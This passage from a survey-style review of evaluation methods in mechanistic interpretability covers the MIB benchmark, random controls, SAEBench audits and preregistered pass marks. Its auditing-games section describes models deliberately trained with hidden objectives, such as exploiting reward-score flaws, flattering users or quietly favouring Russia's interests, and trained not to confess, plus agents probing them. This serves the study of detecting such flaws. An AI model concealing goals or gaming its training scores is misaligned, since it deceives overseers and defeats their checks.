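Circuit research had a different problem, which was that nearly every group tested its circuits in its own way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed the models, the prompts and the second input for each patch, and kept some of the test data private. They also noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. With every component ablated as the zero point,

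f = (circuit's score − ablated score) / (full model's score − ablated score)

Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes and derive two measures from the curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the full model, so lower is better. A score well above 100%, such as the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit's score on sentences with repeated names, improves the first measure and worsens the second.

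Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find an intermediate step of a calculation. In 17 + 25, for example, the model may represent the carried 1. The researcher takes the features that supposedly hold it and patches in their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If these features do represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table gives the percentage of such patches that produced the expected answer in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

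| Variable | DAS | Plain dimensions | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried 1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| City's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| City's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language spoken in the city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) was bound to do well, because it is the only method here that learns its directions from the labelled variable. The comparison between SAE latents and plain dimensions is fairer, since the researchers selected from both with the same supervised procedure. The SAE latents did worse in every row, by 3 to 14 points. On Gemma 2 the gap was sometimes only a point. Mueller and colleagues call the plain dimensions "neurons", but they are the individual numbers in the residual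 stream, so the result doesn't directly show whether MLP neurons are readable. It also concerns only variables the researchers had already defined.

Fewer people have used this benchmark. A workshop on interpreting language models built a competition around it in 2025, and four teams entered ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team improved its circuits by discarding connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample, to address the instability of automatic circuit finders. Another added nonlinear steps to the training of DAS and raised the score for a city's country from 58 to about 70.

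Arad and colleagues warn that this second gain may not be real. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can find variables the model doesn't contain, and a benchmark that scores only the patched answers would give such a map a high score. The simpler of the two new methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Random controls

The 2018 tests on saliency maps and the later ones on SAEs showed that an analysis of a random network can look convincing. Papers mainly about other subjects now include similar controls. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as controls in their study of neurons, and Chanin's audit of SAEBench includes SAEs with random weights and one with a shuffled dictionary.

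Mueller and colleagues gave every connection in a model a random importance score and tested the resulting circuits as a control. On their second measure, where 0 is perfect, these random circuits scored about 0.7, and the best methods scored 0.03 or less on IOI. Information flow routes, a method that selects connections without any intervention, usually beat the random circuits, but on this task it scored 0.83 on Llama, worse than their 0.74. Without the control, nobody could have seen that the method did worse there than random selection.

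Measuring the effect of each connection exactly, by patching, should have been the most accurate method, but it also did worse than the random control. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, it scored 0.28 for recovering the circuit, against 0.44 for random scores (1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues suspect this is partly because the method is so slow that they could run it on only a few examples.

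These papers show that some researchers include a random control, but nobody appears to have counted how many new papers include one.

### Practical tasks and auditing games

Disappointment with SAEs also led more researchers to test methods on practical tasks against the simplest alternative. Google DeepMind's team made this its policy in December 2025. SAEBench includes one such task, which is to remove a model's knowledge of a branch of biology without affecting the rest. Defenders of SAEs have also accepted this kind of test. Jørgensen and Hansen responded to *AxBench* by reporting better steering scores rather than arguing that steering is the wrong test.

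Auditing games are a more elaborate version, in which the organisers train a model to have a hidden flaw and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. This addresses a problem behind many of the failed claims: nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary model, so researchers end up judging their own explanations. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scores used to train it, and had four teams investigate. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

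People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

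With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and didn't use the target's internals. The most successful of them, which had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that use the model's internals raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, because it made the models output confessions to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

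SAEs did help in some cases. One model criticised proposed AI regulations, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. But two of the prompting tools each let the agent notice it in 15 of 16.

A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one, because training on a single narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this concern by testing behaviour that nobody had planted. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of a function called randomNum in a short program as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

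They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the conversation, whether an edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three tools had been useful in auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. Their outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's descriptions stated the cause for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

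The experiment excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the test it was meant to predict, so it provides no evidence about those methods. It does weaken the inference that if a tool that only reads activations can find planted flaws, it can also explain what models ordinarily do.

### Stating the assumptions

The remaining habits are still proposals. Lin and Liu want authors to state the assumptions behind a causal claim before a critic finds them. Their main example is the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, which researchers began to debate only after Makelov and colleagues produced such a patch. Economists already work this way. To claim that a policy raised wages, they have to set out the conditions under which the data would show it.

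Under the proposal, the abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions. For each assumption, the authors would test it, show how the results change if it fails, or describe a finding that would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of the claim without that assumption.

Lin and Liu support the proposal with their audit, in which one coder found no such section in any of ten papers, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Their follow-up on 30 papers had the same result, but it provides almost no evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu nonetheless treat it as their most robust finding.

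On whether the 30 papers disclosed their assumptions even partly, the two coders gave the same answer for 57%. Their habits in using the labels would have produced about 42% agreement by chance. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that they achieved:

(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

Agreement on whether papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of an argument had a kappa of 0.43. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 such papers, depending on how they settled the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. It could just as well mean that abstracts contain too little to code, or that the instructions were vague.

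The proposal doesn't depend on these numbers. A better objection, which Lin and Liu raise themselves, is that authors would soon paste in standard paragraphs. Wang and colleagues could have written in 2022 that their patches activated no dormant routes, and probably everyone would have believed them. The useful part of the proposal is the requirement to test an assumption or say what would refute it. By Lin and Liu's count, none of the ten papers had a test that could fully have refuted its claim, though three had a partial one.

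### Review after publication

The dispute over group-operation networks led Lan and colleagues to propose a permanent public record of checks. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and small corrections that don't merit a paper, and others could add to them at any time. Guidelines would be based on whatever proved useful. The system would also track which claims depend on which. For example, when Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit is not evidence of where a fact is stored, such a record could have flagged every later paper that relied on the inference.

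Researchers already criticize findings and respond to criticism informally. For example, Roger's criticism of Contrast-Consistent Search and Burns's reply appeared on a forum. Lan and colleagues point out that such exchanges are scattered and easily lost. The platform they propose would need many volunteers, though, and the benchmark competition had only four teams, which suggests that volunteers may be hard to find.

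Central replication groups would rely less on volunteers. Lan and colleagues mention one, Second Look Research, which aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work. That is only a stated aim, but because researchers mostly re-test famous claims, a group like this could help by testing others, provided it didn't also choose papers by fame.

### Pass marks fixed in advance

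Authors can often rescue a claim that fails a test by restating it more weakly. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to prevent this by setting four numerical pass marks before analysing a tiny transformer that checks brackets. The explanation had to match the network's outputs and weights to within fixed limits. It also had to predict the effects of patching and of ablating single components, each with a correlation above 0.99.

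The results show how hard it is to write a good test in advance. McCann built the explanation out of the network's own weights, so it automatically passed the test on weights. The first method of predicting patching effects failed, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which in this setting are mathematically identical to the measured effect, apart from small numerical errors. After that, the tests on patching and ablation couldn't fail either. Only the test of the match to the outputs could fail, and its error was 1.74 times the limit.

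McCann reports all of this openly and argues that the marks were still useful because they turned vague disappointments into definite failures. When McCann used one network's explanation to predict the effects in separately trained networks, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure led to the paper's main finding, that such networks store similar features in rotated coordinates. But a fixed number gives little protection if the author can change the procedure that produces it. The plan would have to specify the procedure too, and ideally someone else would check beforehand that a wrong explanation could fail the test.

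### The argument over fixed standards

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability isn't ready for fixed standards because the field is still working out its goals. They think researchers need room to explore without benchmarks, set metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result. The curve detector study gives this view some support, because it used no benchmark and its main finding has held up better than many that came with a benchmark score.

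Potts is sympathetic but thinks a field without benchmarks is harder on newcomers. Someone with an unfashionable idea can get attention by doing well on a shared test. Without such a test, well-known groups attract attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still a "program" after 30 years of intense study. He also grants that benchmarks can lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones, so he suggests making many benchmarks and replacing them often. *AxBench* took a few months and very little money to make. Neither side is neutral, since Potts's own group has gained attention through *AxBench* and Anthropic hardly needs a benchmark to get attention.

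More seriously, a benchmark can become another misleading proxy, as part of SAEBench already has. One of its measures starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as a person's profession and gender. The researcher removes the SAE latents most closely linked to gender and checks how much the classifier improves. Chanin, also a SAEBench author, tested this measure on artificial activations built from known directions. A perfect SAE, with exactly the right directions and coefficients, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When he removed 500 latents instead of 10, the measure had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions, so a developer who relied on it would tend to choose the worse SAE.

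Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. On several measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Only seven of the 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were the old reconstruction scores that SAEBench was supposed to supplement.

Artificial data lets researchers check a measure against the truth, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large standard set. On it, one type of SAE improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. Every feature in the data is a direction, which may not be true in a language model, so doing well on the data doesn't show that an SAE will work on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present doing well on it as a minimum requirement for SAEs.

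Measures could also be required, at minimum, to rank a perfect answer above a random one. Checking this takes much less work than evaluating 200 SAEs. Chanin's audit appeared 14 months after SAEBench, and in that time developers could have been choosing designs by a score that ranks a perfect SAE below some ordinary ones.
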